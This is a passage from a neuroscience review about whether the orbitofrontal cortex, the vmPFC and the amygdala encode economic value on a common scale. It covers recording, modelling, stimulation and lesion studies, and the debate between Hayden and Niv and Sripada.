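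Recordings from monkeys give more precise evidence about bundles. In *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons*, Schultz describes experiments by Pastor-Bernier and colleagues in which OFC neurons responded similarly to bundles that a monkey liked equally, even when the amounts of juice differed. As a monkey drank blackcurrant and grape juice, it became less willing to give up blackcurrant for grape. The neurons' responses changed to match the new preferences, so they reflected the monkey's current valuation of the bundle rather than its contents.

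### A test with gambles

A value scale should also allow a chooser to trade the size of a reward against its probability. *Expected utility theory*, the standard economic account of choice under risk, expresses this in its *continuity axiom*. For any three options that a chooser ranks as best, middle and worst, the axiom requires a probability p at which the chooser is indifferent between the middle option and a gamble that yields the best option with probability p and the worst otherwise. Without such a probability, the chooser would treat one option as infinitely better or worse than another, and no ordinary number could express its value.

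Suppose a monkey chooses between a certain 0.3 ml of juice and a gamble that gives 0.6 ml with probability p and nothing otherwise. A monkey that cared only about the average amount would be indifferent at p = 0.5, so one that is indifferent at p = 0.4 likes risk. If 0.6 ml has a value of 1 and nothing has a value of 0, then 0.3 ml has a value of 0.4 for this monkey.

In *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026) applied this test to neurons. They defined a neuron's indifference point as the probability at which it responded equally to a variable gamble and a fixed option, and compared it with the indifference point from the monkey's choices. Because the two monkeys were generally risk seeking, subjective value differed from average reward, so the researchers could test which one the neurons tracked.

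In one task, monkeys saw a cue that signalled the probability of juice and another that signalled the amount, but had no choice to make. Of 156 amygdala neurons, 17% encoded probability, 25% encoded amount and 6% encoded both. When monkeys had to choose between two options, 12% of 233 neurons encoded both quantities when the first option appeared, and 24% did so when the second appeared. The two tasks differed in other ways, but the result suggests that amygdala neurons combine probability and amount mainly when the animal has to make a decision.

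Of the 28 neurons that encoded both probability and amount for the first option, 16 had indifference points that rose and fell with the monkey's. Across all 28, the average difference between the neurons' indifference points and the monkey's was less than 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the differences had a standard deviation of 0.29, so a single comparison could be far off. The neurons' indifference points still matched the monkey's better than shuffled data did. The experiment supports a shared scale for the amount and probability of juice, but juice was the only reward, so it doesn't show that amygdala neurons put different kinds of reward on that scale.

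### How a circuit could turn values into a choice

Recordings show which variables neurons encode but not how a circuit computes and compares them. In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026) trained artificial networks to choose between goods and then examined how they did it. Each network had 256 units, of which 80% were excitatory and 20% inhibitory. The inputs were the quantity and probability of each good. The networks had to learn from rewards how much each good was worth, using

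value = (worth of the good) × quantity × probability

The networks learned to do this in two stages. The first takes place in the input connections. Across 50 networks trained with different values for one good, the average strength of the connections carrying that good's quantity closely followed the value that each network's choices implied. The preference for one good over another was therefore stored in these connection strengths.

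Multiplying quantity by probability is harder, because units only add their inputs. A threshold makes an approximation possible. For example, a unit with the output

max(0, quantity + probability − 1)

gives 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 when either is 0 and the other is at most 1, exactly as multiplication would. It is wrong in between: for two inputs of 0.5 it gives 0 instead of 0.25. Many units with different weights and thresholds can do better. Battista and colleagues trained some networks on options in which quantity and probability never varied together. These networks then chose well among new combinations of the two, as they should if they had learned something close to multiplication.

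In the second stage, the units within the network compete. Excitatory units for one choice activate inhibitory units, which mainly suppress the excitatory units for the other choice. In a simplified example, two groups start with activity levels of 6 and 5, the values of 2A and 5B. At each step, each group's activity falls by half of the other's current activity, but not below zero.

| Step | Group for A | Group for B |
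|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2.375 | 0 |

The networks turned a small difference in value into a clear choice. When Battista and colleagues removed the connections among the units, the networks still carried information about value but could no longer produce a choice.

Battista and colleagues trained 20 networks on five tasks, and units resembling the three types of OFC neuron emerged in all of them. At the peak, around 40–50% of units encoded one of the main variables, a proportion they describe as consistent with OFC recordings. One group of units served all five tasks, and silencing it impaired performance on all of them. Other groups specialized in choosing among three goods or in remembering the first option until the second arrived.

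The training method makes some of these resemblances less surprising. Each network was trained to predict its future reward as well as to choose, which would encourage units to encode chosen value even if choosing did not require it. But silencing the excitatory chosen-value units impaired choices, so the trained networks did use them. The reward also measured every good on a single scale from the start. The model therefore shows how a circuit can learn and use a common currency that its training supplies, but not how an animal with separate needs for food, water and rest would develop one.

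### A shared scale in several places

Evidence that neurons use a shared scale does not show that they do so in only one place. In 2011, Padoa-Schioppa and Cai proposed that the OFC's primary function is to compute the identity and value of goods. Grabenhorst and colleagues instead suggest that the amygdala, the OFC and the dopamine neurons of the midbrain together form a distributed valuation system. Battista and colleagues, including Padoa-Schioppa, do not assume that the OFC is the only site, although they cite experiments in which electrically stimulating it changed monkeys' choices.

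Within the frontal lobes, the monkey evidence comes mainly from single-neuron studies of the central OFC, whereas human scans often show value signals closer to the midline. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai find this puzzling because the two areas connect to different parts of the brain and have few connections with each other. fMRI works poorly in the central OFC, so human scans may misplace the signal. Signals near the midline may also partly reflect bodily responses to reward, such as changes in heart rate, rather than value itself.

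A value signal in one region could also be a copy of one computed elsewhere. *Neuronal activity in the gustatory cortex during economic choice* examined whether offer values (the values of the individual options) originate in the main cortical area for taste, which sends signals to the OFC. Neurons there encoded the flavour, quantity and value of the juice a monkey chose, but not offer values. The OFC therefore doesn't seem to receive its offer values from the taste cortex.

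Species differ in what the values are attached to. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, found that mice trade one juice against another much as monkeys do. Their lateral OFC also has separate groups of neurons for the value of each option, the value of the chosen option and the choice itself. But these neurons represent the options by side, left or right, whereas those in monkeys represent them by juice. A mouse therefore has to link each juice to its current side before comparing them, a step that the monkey's OFC can leave until after the choice.

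## The dispute over whether the brain computes value at all

Neurons can track value closely without encoding it. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) argue that people and animals do not normally compute value to make choices. They define value strictly, as a number for the worth of a single item, on a scale that covers every kind of good and doesn't depend on what else is on offer. They accept that people can work out such numbers when they need to.

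Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, defends the opposite view with a looser definition. He requires a common currency to represent, on a single scale, how good the alternatives are or how much better one is than another. He treats the claim that the brain uses such a currency as an empirical one that may hold for some kinds of decision and fail for others. Some of the disagreement arises because the two sides define the term differently.

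### Inferring value from choice

Researchers infer value from choices, so anything else that influences choice will also correlate with the value they infer. For example, a monkey may pay more attention to a juice it likes and respond more vigorously to get it. Hayden and Niv cite experiments in which people came to prefer certain unchanged items after training that drew attention to them. If a neuron fires more for such an item after the training, it might encode value or only preference. To tell which, researchers would need a case where the two differ, but they can measure value only through preference.

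Neurons that only identify options can appear to encode their value. Suppose each neuron's responses to three options differ in strength arbitrarily. Two of the six possible orders of response strength run from the best option to the worst or from the worst to the best, so a third of the neurons would seem to track value. This explanation works less well for the juice experiments of Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, which used many different amounts of juice.

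Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test, based on additivity. A monkey learns that one picture promises 0.05 ml of juice and another 0.10 ml, then sees two 0.05 ml offers together for the first time. Neurons that encode value should respond to the pair much as they do to the single 0.10 ml offer. Their response should also stay the same if the researchers change the monkey's preference without changing the juice, for instance by showing it one picture more often. Hayden and Niv knew of no experiment that had run this test.

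Cross and colleagues' bidding experiment comes close to the first half of the test, since decoders trained on single items predicted the value of pairs. But people in that experiment valued a pair at less than the sum of its parts, so even a perfect value signal would fail a strict additivity test. A fairer test would compare the pair with a single item that the chooser likes equally. On the second half, Hayden and Niv report that OFC activity does change when training shifts preferences. Someone who thinks the brain computes value could reply that the training changed the items' value, but this is the kind of reasoning that Hayden and Niv criticize as circular.

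Sripada's answer depends on distinguishing *axiomatic* from *mechanistic* value. Axiomatic value, which economists use, is a summary of consistent preferences and need not exist in the brain. People only have to choose as if they were maximizing it, and Milton Friedman compared them to a billiards player who makes excellent shots as if he knew geometry. Mechanistic value, which neuroscientists use, is a quantity inside the chooser that produces the preferences. Researchers could in principle test for it by altering it and seeing whether choices change. Sripada says his view would be false if the specific models of how brains learn and compare values are wrong, and he accepts that the evidence for them is not yet decisive.

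### When the alternatives change

In 1999 Tremblay and Schultz found that OFC neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better, but strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv consider this typical and see the menu-invariant responses that Padoa-Schioppa and Assad reported in 2008 as the exception. Range adaptation could explain the result, but Hayden and Niv think it simpler to say that the neurons encode relative preference. A relative signal, like a chosen-value signal, can't be the input to the comparison it reflects. When monkeys see two offers in succession, activity during the second also tends to reflect the difference between them.

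Choices also depend on the alternatives. Suppose an employer is equally inclined to hire A, who has the better personality, and B, who has the better work ethic. Adding a third candidate who closely resembles A reduces A's chance of being hired more than B's. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, argue that effects like this are hard to explain if there is a single scale of value, because such a scale would fix how much of one quality makes up for a lack of another. In their own example, a university compares a researcher who has a citation index of 62 and a teaching score of 4 out of 10 with one who has 40 and 7. They deny that there is any general scale on which 22 points of citations could outweigh 3 points of teaching. The university has to decide which standard applies, and the candidates are comparable only by that standard.

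Sripada replies that such effects rule out axiomatic value but not mechanistic value. In *multi-attribute decision field theory*, a chooser attends to one quality at a time, compares the options on it and adds up their advantages until one option reaches a threshold. In a simplified version, attention to personality decides half the hires and attention to work ethic decides the other half. When A and B are the only candidates, each wins 50% of the time. When S is added, B still wins 50%, but A and S win only about 25% each. The model reproduces the effect while adding up all the advantages on one scale.

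This is a good answer to the claim that a common scale makes context effects impossible. But A's total in the model depends on who else has applied, so it isn't a value in Hayden and Niv's sense. It does satisfy Sripada's definition, which allows a currency to represent only differences. A circuit that worked this way would also produce relative signals like those Tremblay and Schultz reported.

### Choosing by rules of thumb

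People often choose by *heuristics*, or shortcuts, without working out a total value for each option. The *priority heuristic* compares options on the most important feature first and moves to the next only if the difference is too small to matter. For example, someone looking for a flat might take the cheaper of two if the rents differ by more than $100, and otherwise take the larger.

| Flat | Monthly rent | Size |
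|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | 50 m² |
| B | $1,080 | 60 m² |
| C | $1,160 | 70 m² |

This person prefers B to A and C to B, because in each pair the rents are close and the preferred flat is larger. But C's rent is $160 higher than A's, so the person prefers A to C. These preferences aren't transitive, so no set of values fits them. Hayden and Niv cite evidence that people tend to compare options feature by feature instead of fully evaluating one before turning to the next.

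Hayden and Niv also warn that a system can generate signals that look like value without computing any option's overall value. When a swarm of bees needs a new home, scouts inspect sites that differ in about 20 relevant ways. Each scout assesses only three or four of these, and does so poorly. It then advertises the site to other bees, which may visit and advertise it too, and the swarm chooses a site mainly through this feedback. The advertising correlates with a site's overall quality even though no bee has assessed that quality. The example supports Hayden and Niv's argument less than it might, because the scouts' signals still place sites on a single scale, however roughly.

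Sripada concedes that a person applying a heuristic doesn't choose among the options directly by value. He argues that value enters earlier, when the person decides which strategy to use. Here he separates a currency for comparing *options* from a *meta-level* currency for comparing strategies or decision systems. Lieder and Griffiths, whose model he relies on, propose that people learn from experience what each strategy is worth in a given kind of situation:

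value of a strategy = expected benefit of the choice − cost of time and effort

Suppose a full calculation finds the better flat 95% of the time and takes effort equivalent to 0.3 units of value, while a heuristic finds it 85% of the time and takes 0.05 units of effort. If the better flat is worth 1 unit more, the average gain after subtracting effort is 0.65 for the full calculation and 0.80 for the heuristic. If it is worth 10 units more, the gains are 9.2 and 8.45, so the full calculation is worth the extra effort.

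Some evidence supports cost-benefit weighing of this kind. Kool, Gershman and Cushman found that higher rewards made people rely more on planning, but only in tasks where planning improved their results. If people just tried harder when more was at stake, they would have planned more in the other tasks too.

The meta-level currency also lets Sripada explain how decision systems with incompatible outputs could compete. Suppose a planning system gives option A a value of 12 and option B a value of 4, while a habit system simply recommends B. The brain can't compare 12 with a recommendation because they share no unit. It could instead compare how accurate, fast and effortless each system has been, and follow the better one. But this currency measures how worthwhile it is to rely on a system, so its existence wouldn't show that the brain puts food and water on one scale when it chooses between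 them.

### Learning what to do without learning values

Hayden and Niv's main example of learning a policy directly is the *actor-critic* algorithm, which some researchers think the basal ganglia implement. The critic learns how much reward to expect in a situation, averaged over the actions the agent tends to take. The actor holds a weight for each action, which determines how likely the agent is to take it. After each action, the algorithm computes a prediction error, the reward received minus the critic's estimate. A positive error raises the weight of that action and a negative one lowers it.

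In the example, four actions lead to 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. If the agent starts by choosing among them at random, the critic learns to predict (1 + 2 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.25 drops.

| Action | Drops of juice | Early prediction error | Possible final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | +0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | +0.75 | 0 |

The agent soon favours the last two actions, and the critic's expectation rises towards 3. If the agent happens to choose action 3 more often early on, that action's weight rises faster, so the agent chooses it even more often and may eventually choose it every time. The weights are then 0, 0, 1 and 0, so action 4 has the same weight as action 1 although it yields three times as much juice. The critic holds only the number 3 for the whole situation. Nobody could recover the four amounts from these numbers, because rewards of 0,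 1, 3 and 2 drops could have produced the same ones. If action 3 became unavailable, an agent with only these weights would have no reason to prefer action 4 to action 1.

Hayden and Niv cite two experiments suggesting that people learn this way. Li and Daw (2011) showed people the outcomes of both the option they chose and the one they rejected. People's choices and brain activity suggested that they adjusted their preferences for the two options in opposite directions, as they would if they were learning which to choose rather than what each was worth. Palminteri and colleagues (2015) had people learn which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of another two brought punishments less often. They then asked people to choose between the poorer rewarding option and the better punishing one. People tended to choose the punishing option, which had been the better one in its pair,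 although the rewarding option was worth more.

The second result rules out learning of absolute values, but a person who stored each option's value relative to its context would make the same mistake. In their 2024 review, *Representational spaces in orbitofrontal and ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, Moneta, Grossman and Schuck favour that kind of explanation for a similar experiment. People learned about one set of options worth 14 to 50 points and another worth 14 to 86. When they later chose between options from different sets, they based their choices on how good each option had been within its own set.

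Sripada replies by distinguishing a currency used in learning from one used in deciding. The actor's weights may not contain values, but the rewards that adjusted them had to be on a common scale. If an agent learns from both food and safety, the algorithm has to add the two to determine whether a weight should go up or down. He also argues that a fully trained policy conveys information about value, because it identifies the actions that bring the most reward.

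### Whether a currency used only in learning counts

Sripada's point about learning is correct, but Hayden and Niv had largely granted it, saying that an algorithm that adds up future rewards needs them to be on a common scale. Their claim is about what the brain computes when it chooses, and Sripada agrees with them about agents that learn policies directly. His reply therefore defends a different claim from the one they attacked. The trained weights also don't meet his own definition of a currency, because they show which action is best but not by how much.

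Padoa-Schioppa, whose recordings provide some of the main evidence for a common currency, would probably object to this defence. Barack quotes him as writing that, in principle, the values in economic choice and those in learning theory "have nothing to do with one another". If the brain used a reward scale only for learning, there would be no reason to expect offer-value neurons in the OFC of a well-trained monkey.

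The two claims also predict different responses to devaluation. Behaviour should change at once if animals work out values when they choose, but only with new experience if they follow a learned policy, unless that policy already takes hunger into account. Animals show both patterns, depending on the task and their training, so neither claim is likely to explain all behaviour.

Sripada's narrower claim still matters for an animal with several needs, because something has to weigh food against safety at least while the animal learns. But the claim doesn't establish that the brain has a centralized objective. After learning, behaviour depends on the policy, and the brain no longer has to represent the value scale that shaped it.

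### Comparing options one attribute at a time

If monkeys and people compare options feature by feature, neurons might encode those comparisons instead of total values. Perkins and Rich tested this in two monkeys in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values* (2025). Each option was a pair of bars, one showing how sweet a drink was and the other how likely the monkey was to get it. A weighted sum of sweetness and probability fitted the monkeys' choices better than the product of the two.

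With a weighted sum, choices alone can't show whether a monkey adds first or compares first, because the result is the same:

(wₛs₁ + wₚp₁) − (wₛs₂ + wₚp₂) = wₛ(s₁ − s₂) + wₚ(p₁ − p₂)

Perkins and Rich therefore made some comparisons harder than others. Each bar's colour showed whether taller meant better or worse. The monkeys made more mistakes when the two sweetness bars followed opposite conventions and the two probability bars did too, but not when the conventions differed between the two bars of a single option. This suggests that the monkeys compared sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability.

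The researchers recorded 322 OFC neurons. At any moment, about 10% encoded both attributes of the chosen option, as a value signal should, while 20–30% encoded just one attribute of one option. The clearest sign of comparison was that neurons tended to fire more when the bar the monkey was looking at had a high value, and less when the matching bar of the other option did. If the signal were simply the difference between the two bars, sweetness levels of 4 and 2 would give 4 − 2 = 2 while the monkey looked at the first bar and 2 − 4 = −2 once it looked at the second. The average signal did reverse this way about 200 milliseconds after the eyes moved.

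These results are evidence against the idea that the OFC always adds up each option's attributes before comparing the options. A monkey that gives up some sweetness for a better chance of a drink still needs a common scale, with weights wₛ and wₚ that set the exchange rate between the two. Showing the attributes as separate bars may also have encouraged the monkeys to compare them separately. Perkins and Rich discuss another experiment that revealed attributes one by one. When the first two belonged to the same option, OFC neurons responded as if they were combining them. Perkins and Rich suggest that the vmPFC may compare whole options, especially when the options have no attributes in common.

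People differ in how they make such comparisons. Le Houcq Corbi and Soutschek (2024), in *Neural reward system reflects individual value comparison strategy in cost-benefit decisions*, scanned 35 people as they chose, for example, between €3 now and €5 in 90 days. In another task, they chose between keeping money and sharing it. The researchers fitted two models to each person's choices and reaction times. The option-wise model reduces each reward according to its delay and then compares the results:

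value = reward / (1 + k × delay)

If k is 0.01 per day, €5 in 90 days is worth 5/1.9 = €2.63, so the person takes the €3. The attribute-wise model instead weighs the extra €2 against the extra 90 days. If each euro counts for 1 and each day for 0.02, the money counts for 2 and the delay for 1.8, so the person waits. Unlike the two routes to a weighted sum, these models can lead to different choices, and they did so in 24% of trials involving delays.

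The attribute-wise model fitted choices about delay better on average, while neither model was better for choices about sharing. Across the group, striatal activity fitted both models about equally well. But people whose choices fitted one model better also tended to have striatal activity that fitted it better (correlations of 0.39 for delay and 0.44 for sharing). Le Houcq Corbi and Soutschek did not find this relation in the vmPFC. They also reanalysed data from 56 people and found that a drug that blocks dopamine receptors weakened each person's usual strategy. Without a second placebo session, though, they couldn't fully rule out regression to the mean.

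Correlations of this size explain only 15–19% of the variation between people. Still, a researcher who tested only the option-wise model would have found a significant "value signal" in the striatum, even though some participants were probably not computing such values.

### A map of magnitude and probability in the vmPFC

The brain could also represent options as points on a map, with reward size on one axis and probability on the other. Veselic, Muller and colleagues (2025), in *A cognitive map for value-guided choice in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, found signs of such a map in macaques. They looked for a pattern known from *grid cells*, neurons that help animals navigate. A grid cell fires at places that form a triangular lattice across the floor. Movement along the lattice's axes, which lie 60 degrees apart, should produce stronger activity than movement in directions between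 them.

In a preprint, Veselic, Muller and colleagues (2023) taught two monkeys five pictures for reward size and five for probability, then had them choose between options that combined one of each. The "movement" was the step from one option to the other on the map. Just before a choice, the strength of theta, a slow electrical rhythm, in the vmPFC varied with the direction of this step and peaked every 60 degrees. The effect was significant across 16 recording sessions, though in only four of them individually, and it appeared again in a second dataset.

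The same recordings help explain why value signals in the vmPFC are easier to detect with human brain scans than with electrodes. At first, the researchers found no signal for chosen value in 160 vmPFC neurons, although neurons in the OFC and two other frontal areas had one. When they aligned the firing to the theta rhythm, they found a chosen-value signal that averaging over several cycles had hidden. It appeared one cycle after the grid-like signal.

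The map doesn't replace value, because whether a step from a small, likely reward to a large, unlikely one is an improvement depends on how much the monkey cares about size and probability, not just on the step's direction and length. The code also depends partly on context. The lattice kept its orientation between sessions with the same pictures, but not when new pictures stood for the same sizes and probabilities. The individual neurons with the highest grid scores had irregular firing patterns, so the evidence for true grid cells is indirect.

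Results in people are mixed. *Grid-like entorhinal representation of an abstract value space during prospective decision making* reports a grid-like code in the entorhinal cortex, a region beside the hippocampus, but none in the vmPFC. It suggests that the vmPFC may convert the map into a single value difference. Orloff (2025) found a one-dimensional value signal in the vmPFC and grid-like codes in both the entorhinal and medial prefrontal cortex.

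### Value as part of a task state

Some researchers think that value is only one part of what the OFC represents. They think it tracks the *task state*, which is all the information an animal needs to predict what will happen next, including things it can't currently see. The current rule is one such state, so this theory accounts for the rule neurons that Wallis, Anderson and Miller found in the OFC, while a pure value theory does not.

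Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, describe an experiment that separates task state from value. Rats alternated between two sequences of odours that had the same odours and rewards in the middle section. A neuron that encoded only smell or value would respond the same way in that section of both sequences, but the researchers could decode from OFC neurons which sequence the rat was in. Zhou and colleagues add that experiments which vary only one or two features of a reward probably overestimate the number of value neurons, because a neuron that responds to the amount of juice will look like one that responds to value.

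The state of the task can also determine which value the brain represents. In an experiment by Moneta and colleagues, people learned how many points four colours and four directions of motion were worth. They then chose between moving, coloured stimuli, with a cue telling them whether colour or motion counted. The researchers could decode both the value of the best option and the current context from the same part of the vmPFC. This area also represented the value that the ignored feature would have had, which competed with the relevant value. When the context signal was strong, the ignored value had less effect on the value signal.

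Task-state theorists don't deny that the OFC contributes to valuation. Barack points out that the hippocampus and anterior cingulate cortex also represent task states, so their theory may be too general to explain what is special about the OFC.

Artificial networks show how value and task states could become mixed. Moneta and colleagues review networks trained by reinforcement learning, some of which learn to predict the value of every action. Even in these, the layers near the output do not sort situations by value alone. In a network that learned to play Atari games, those layers also grouped screens that looked alike or called for similar strategies. In another network, trained on a spatial task, between 10% and 50% of the units were selective for value. Training a system to maximize reward therefore doesn't ensure that it mainly represents value. Few studies have compared such networks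 directly with the OFC or vmPFC, and one that tested the Atari network found no match.

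## What happens to choice when value regions are damaged, silenced or stimulated

If choices depend on a value signal in one region, interfering with that region should change them in predictable ways. For the monkey in the earlier example, one drop of juice A is worth three drops of juice B. Its choices can be described by this relative value and by k, which measures how consistent they are. If silencing a region left the monkey able to see the quantities but unable to tell what each juice was worth, the relative value would fall to 1 and the monkey would take the larger amount. If the intervention only added noise, k would fall. Exciting the neurons for juice A should raise the relative value.

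| Effect of the intervention | Relative value | k | Takes 2A over 5B | Takes 1A over 6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 | 71% | 3% |
| Removes the juices' worth | 1 | 5 | 1% | under 1% |
| Adds noise | 3 | 2 | 59% | 20% |
| Adds value to A | 4 | 5 | 91% | 12% |

Stimulation can show that a region influences choices, but only silencing or damage can show that choices need it.

### Stimulating the monkey OFC

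Neurons for different juices lie side by side in the OFC, so an electrode excites both kinds at once. Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*, got round this problem by using range adaptation, which makes a few extra spikes correspond to more value for a juice whose offers cover a wider range. The predicted effect is

change in relative value = (δr / Δr) × (ΔV_A − ΔV_B)

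where δr is the extra firing that the current causes, Δr is the neurons' full range of firing rates, and ΔV_A and ΔV_B are the ranges of value for the two juices, measured in drops of B. Suppose both groups of neurons fire 0 to 12 spikes per second, while offers of A are worth 0 to 12 drops of B and offers of B are worth 0 to 6. One extra spike per second then adds 1 to the value of A and 0.5 to the value of B. The relative value rises by 0.5, from 3 to 3.5.

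Two monkeys chose between juices shown side by side, and on about half the trials they received a current of 50 microamps. Over 97 sessions, their choices tended to shift towards the juice with the wider range. The size of the shift correlated with the difference in range at 0.53 in one monkey and 0.29 in the other, so this difference explained about 28% and 8% of the variation between sessions. The monkeys also responded faster during stimulation, as they normally do when the offers are more valuable.

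A referee suggested in the published *Peer Review File* that the current might instead have stopped the monkeys from evaluating either juice, so that they fell back on the one they usually chose, often the one with the wider range. Ballesta and colleagues therefore looked at 31 sessions in which the monkeys had chosen the two juices about equally often, and the effect was still there. They also ran 33 pairs of sessions with the same juices and electrode position but different ranges, and the bias generally changed as predicted. Exciting chosen-good or chosen-value neurons should not produce this bias, because chosen-good neurons don't adapt to the range and chosen-value neurons adapt to the larger of the two ranges, whichever juice it belongs to. That leaves the offer-value neurons, so the experiment is good evidence that their activity affects choices.

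In a second task, the monkeys saw the two offers one after the other. A current of 100 µA or more during one offer biased their choices towards the other. The bias was small. In one example session, it would have raised the chance of choosing the second offer from about 51% to 53% when the two offers were equally attractive. The current also made choices less consistent, but only when it came during the second offer.

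Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, repeated this task with much weaker currents. The table combines their results with the earlier ones.

| Current | Bias towards the juice with the wider range | Bias towards the offer shown without current | Less consistent choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 µA | no | no | yes, during the second offer |
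| 25 µA | weak | no | no |
| 50 µA | yes | yes | no |
| 100 µA or more | no | yes | yes, during the second offer |

A monkey can compare the offers only once it has seen both. Ballesta and colleagues therefore conclude that the weakest currents disrupted the comparison without changing the values, and that at least part of the comparison happens in the OFC. Using weak currents also makes it less likely that the effect came from nerve fibres passing through the area, a concern another referee had raised about the strong currents. But the inconsistency disappeared at 25 and 50 µA and returned at higher currents, so the explanation requires different mechanisms for the weakest and strongest currents. The researchers speculate that the weakest currents mainly excite inhibitory neurons.

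The same referee argued that if the OFC compares the offers, applying current during the second offer should also disturb the value of the first. Ballesta and colleagues replied that offer-value neurons stop signalling the first offer before the second appears, and that the brain may store the first offer's value in some other way. Some trace of that value seems to be available in the OFC when the second offer appears. Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019), in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, found that many neurons there encode the difference in value between the two options at that point.

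WashU Medicine, Padoa-Schioppa's medical school, announced the 2020 results as evidence that values computed in the OFC are "a necessary part of making a choice". Stimulation can't show that they are necessary, because another circuit might produce the same choices if the OFC were silent. There is also no comparable evidence from people yet. In *Mapping the Effects of Intracranial Electrical Stimulation of the Human Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Pantis, Lyu and colleagues describe earlier findings as mixed and note that several haven't been replicated.

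### Silencing the OFC in rats and mice

Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, tested whether choice depends on the OFC. Six rats chose between two flavours of food pellet by touching one of two screens. The shape of the symbol on each screen indicated the flavour, and its number of segments indicated the number of pellets. On half the trials, light silenced the medial OFC from the start of the trial until the rat touched a screen.

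The relative value averaged 1.65 whether the light was on or off, and the experiment could have detected a change of about a tenth. If the rats needed the medial OFC to value each flavour, the relative value should have moved towards 1 with the light on. In the 31 sessions with stronger preferences, the average was 2.04 with the light on and 2.03 with it off. The rats' choices were equally consistent in both conditions. The same laboratory had earlier silenced the lateral OFC during this task, also without affecting choices.

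These conclusions depend on the light having silenced the neurons. The journal *eLife* at first rejected the 2018 paper because its reviewers doubted this. One reviewer thought testing began two to three weeks after the researchers injected the virus that makes neurons sensitive to light, which might have been too early for the virus to work. The researchers had confirmed that the method worked in slices of brain tissue and in a task where rats had to work harder for each successive reward, but both checks came weeks after the choice experiment. Gardner and colleagues replied that the two to three weeks were only the recovery period. Testing had begun seven to eight weeks after surgery and continued for about eight more, and the light had no effect on choices in any third of that time. The last choice sessions came only about a week before the effort task.

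The reply settles the timing question, but the evidence that the silencing was strong enough is less complete. In the effort task, silencing made the rats stop only about two trials earlier, an effect the reviewer called small but consistent.

Kuwabara and colleagues obtained the opposite result when they silenced the lateral OFC in seven mice choosing between water and sugar water. In every mouse, the relative value of the two drinks varied more from session to session, and choices became less consistent. The mice seemed to fall back on simpler habits. Five of the seven showed stronger side biases, and five were more strongly influenced by which drink they had chosen on the previous trial. The light used for silencing had no such effects in three control mice whose neurons did not respond to it.

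Both laboratories mixed silenced and normal trials at random, so other circuits had little time to adapt. But Gardner and colleagues inhibited OFC neurons directly, while Kuwabara and colleagues excited the inhibitory neurons around them, which often shuts an area down more completely. Some OFC activity may therefore have survived in the rats and been enough for the task. However, silencing the lateral OFC in the earlier rat experiment was strong enough to disrupt a different kind of behaviour, the response to a food that has lost its value.

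### Why devaluation is a harder test

In a typical devaluation test, a monkey learns that one picture leads to peanuts and another to raisins. After eating its fill of peanuts, a healthy monkey switches to the raisin picture.

An animal that relied only on stored values would get this wrong. Suppose experience has given the peanut picture a value of 10 and the raisin picture a value of 6. After the meal, peanuts are worth only 2 to the animal, but the stored value stays at 10 until the animal chooses that picture again and is disappointed. To switch immediately, it has to recall which food each picture leads to and use that food's current value, which is 2 for peanuts and 6 for raisins. If damage disrupted this process, the animal could still learn which pictures bring rewards but could not take the meal into account.

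OFC damage has roughly this effect. According to the review *Economic and social values in the brain* (2023), people with damage to the vmPFC, which the review defines to include the medial OFC, can learn which pictures reliably bring rewards. But they keep choosing pictures associated with a food they have just eaten until full, and they usually have trouble when the rewarded and unrewarded options are swapped. In monkeys, removing the OFC also slowed learning about rule changes in the card-sorting task. The activity of OFC neurons fits this account too. In *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz found that this activity follows a monkey's preferences as they change with satiety.

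The deficit depends on what the animal has learned. In *Functional heterogeneity within the rodent lateral orbitofrontal cortex dissociates outcome devaluation*, Panayi and Killcross (2018) found that rats with lateral OFC lesions failed the devaluation test when a cue had predicted the food, but passed it when they had earned the food by their own actions. In *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, rats also passed a test with levers after researchers disconnected the OFC from part of the thalamus. Rats therefore seem to need the OFC to judge the current value of what a cue predicts, but can use other circuits to judge the value of what an action brings.

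In *Specialized areas for value updating and goal selection*, researchers silenced either the front or the back part of the OFC in five monkeys, before or after the monkeys had eaten their fill of one food. The effects differed markedly depending on which part was silenced and when. The researchers conclude that the OFC has separate areas for updating the value of a food and for choosing on the basis of the new value.

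Shi (2021), in *Causal Function and Bias Correlation of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in Economic Choices*, counts the OFC as one of only two areas known to affect devaluation and cites this as support for its role in economic choice. However, silencing the lateral OFC in rats disrupted their response to devalued food but left their choices between pellets intact, so one ability can be impaired without the other.

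### Preferences after vmPFC damage

EVR, one of the best-known patients with damage to this part of the brain, could spend hours deciding where to eat. He compared the restaurants' seating, menus and management, drove to each one to see how busy it was, and still couldn't choose. Most patients in group studies have much milder problems. *Economic and social values in the brain* reports that they make choices readily, although in several studies they were less consistent than other people, sometimes choosing A over B, B over C and C over A.

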